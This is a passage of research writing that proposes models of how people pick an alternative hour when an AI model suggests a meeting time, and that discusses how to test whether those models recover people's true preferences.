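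Most people probably follow a mixture of these rules. A simple model would give the probability of naming hour q after the assistant proposes p as

P(q | p) ∝ exp(β · r(q) + a · u(q) + b · g(q) + c · e(q) − d · |q − p|)

where r(q) is the person's own reward for the hour, and u(q), g(q) and e(q) measure how usual, considerate and expected it is. The last term is the distance from the proposed hour. If β is large and the other weights are zero, people name their favourites. If only a is large, they name the usual hour.

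Researchers should compare this model with a two-stage model, in which custom, norms, expectation and distance determine which hour comes to mind, and reward determines only whether the person says it. The models differ most for people whose favourite hour is unusual. In the first model, someone who prefers 19:00 strongly enough will name it. In the two-stage model, she won't name it if it never comes to mind, however much she would like it, and she may accept a mediocre proposal without comment.

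The model that better predicts new participants' corrections would be the better account of how people choose foils. However, Milli and Dragan showed that a model can predict behaviour better without improving inferences about reward. The researchers would therefore also need to use each model to infer the new participants' preferences from their corrections, then compare those inferred preferences with the rankings the participants gave.

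The fitted weights might not apply beyond scheduling. Someone editing an email has far more than nine alternatives, and a user replying between two calls may give her reply less thought than a study participant would.
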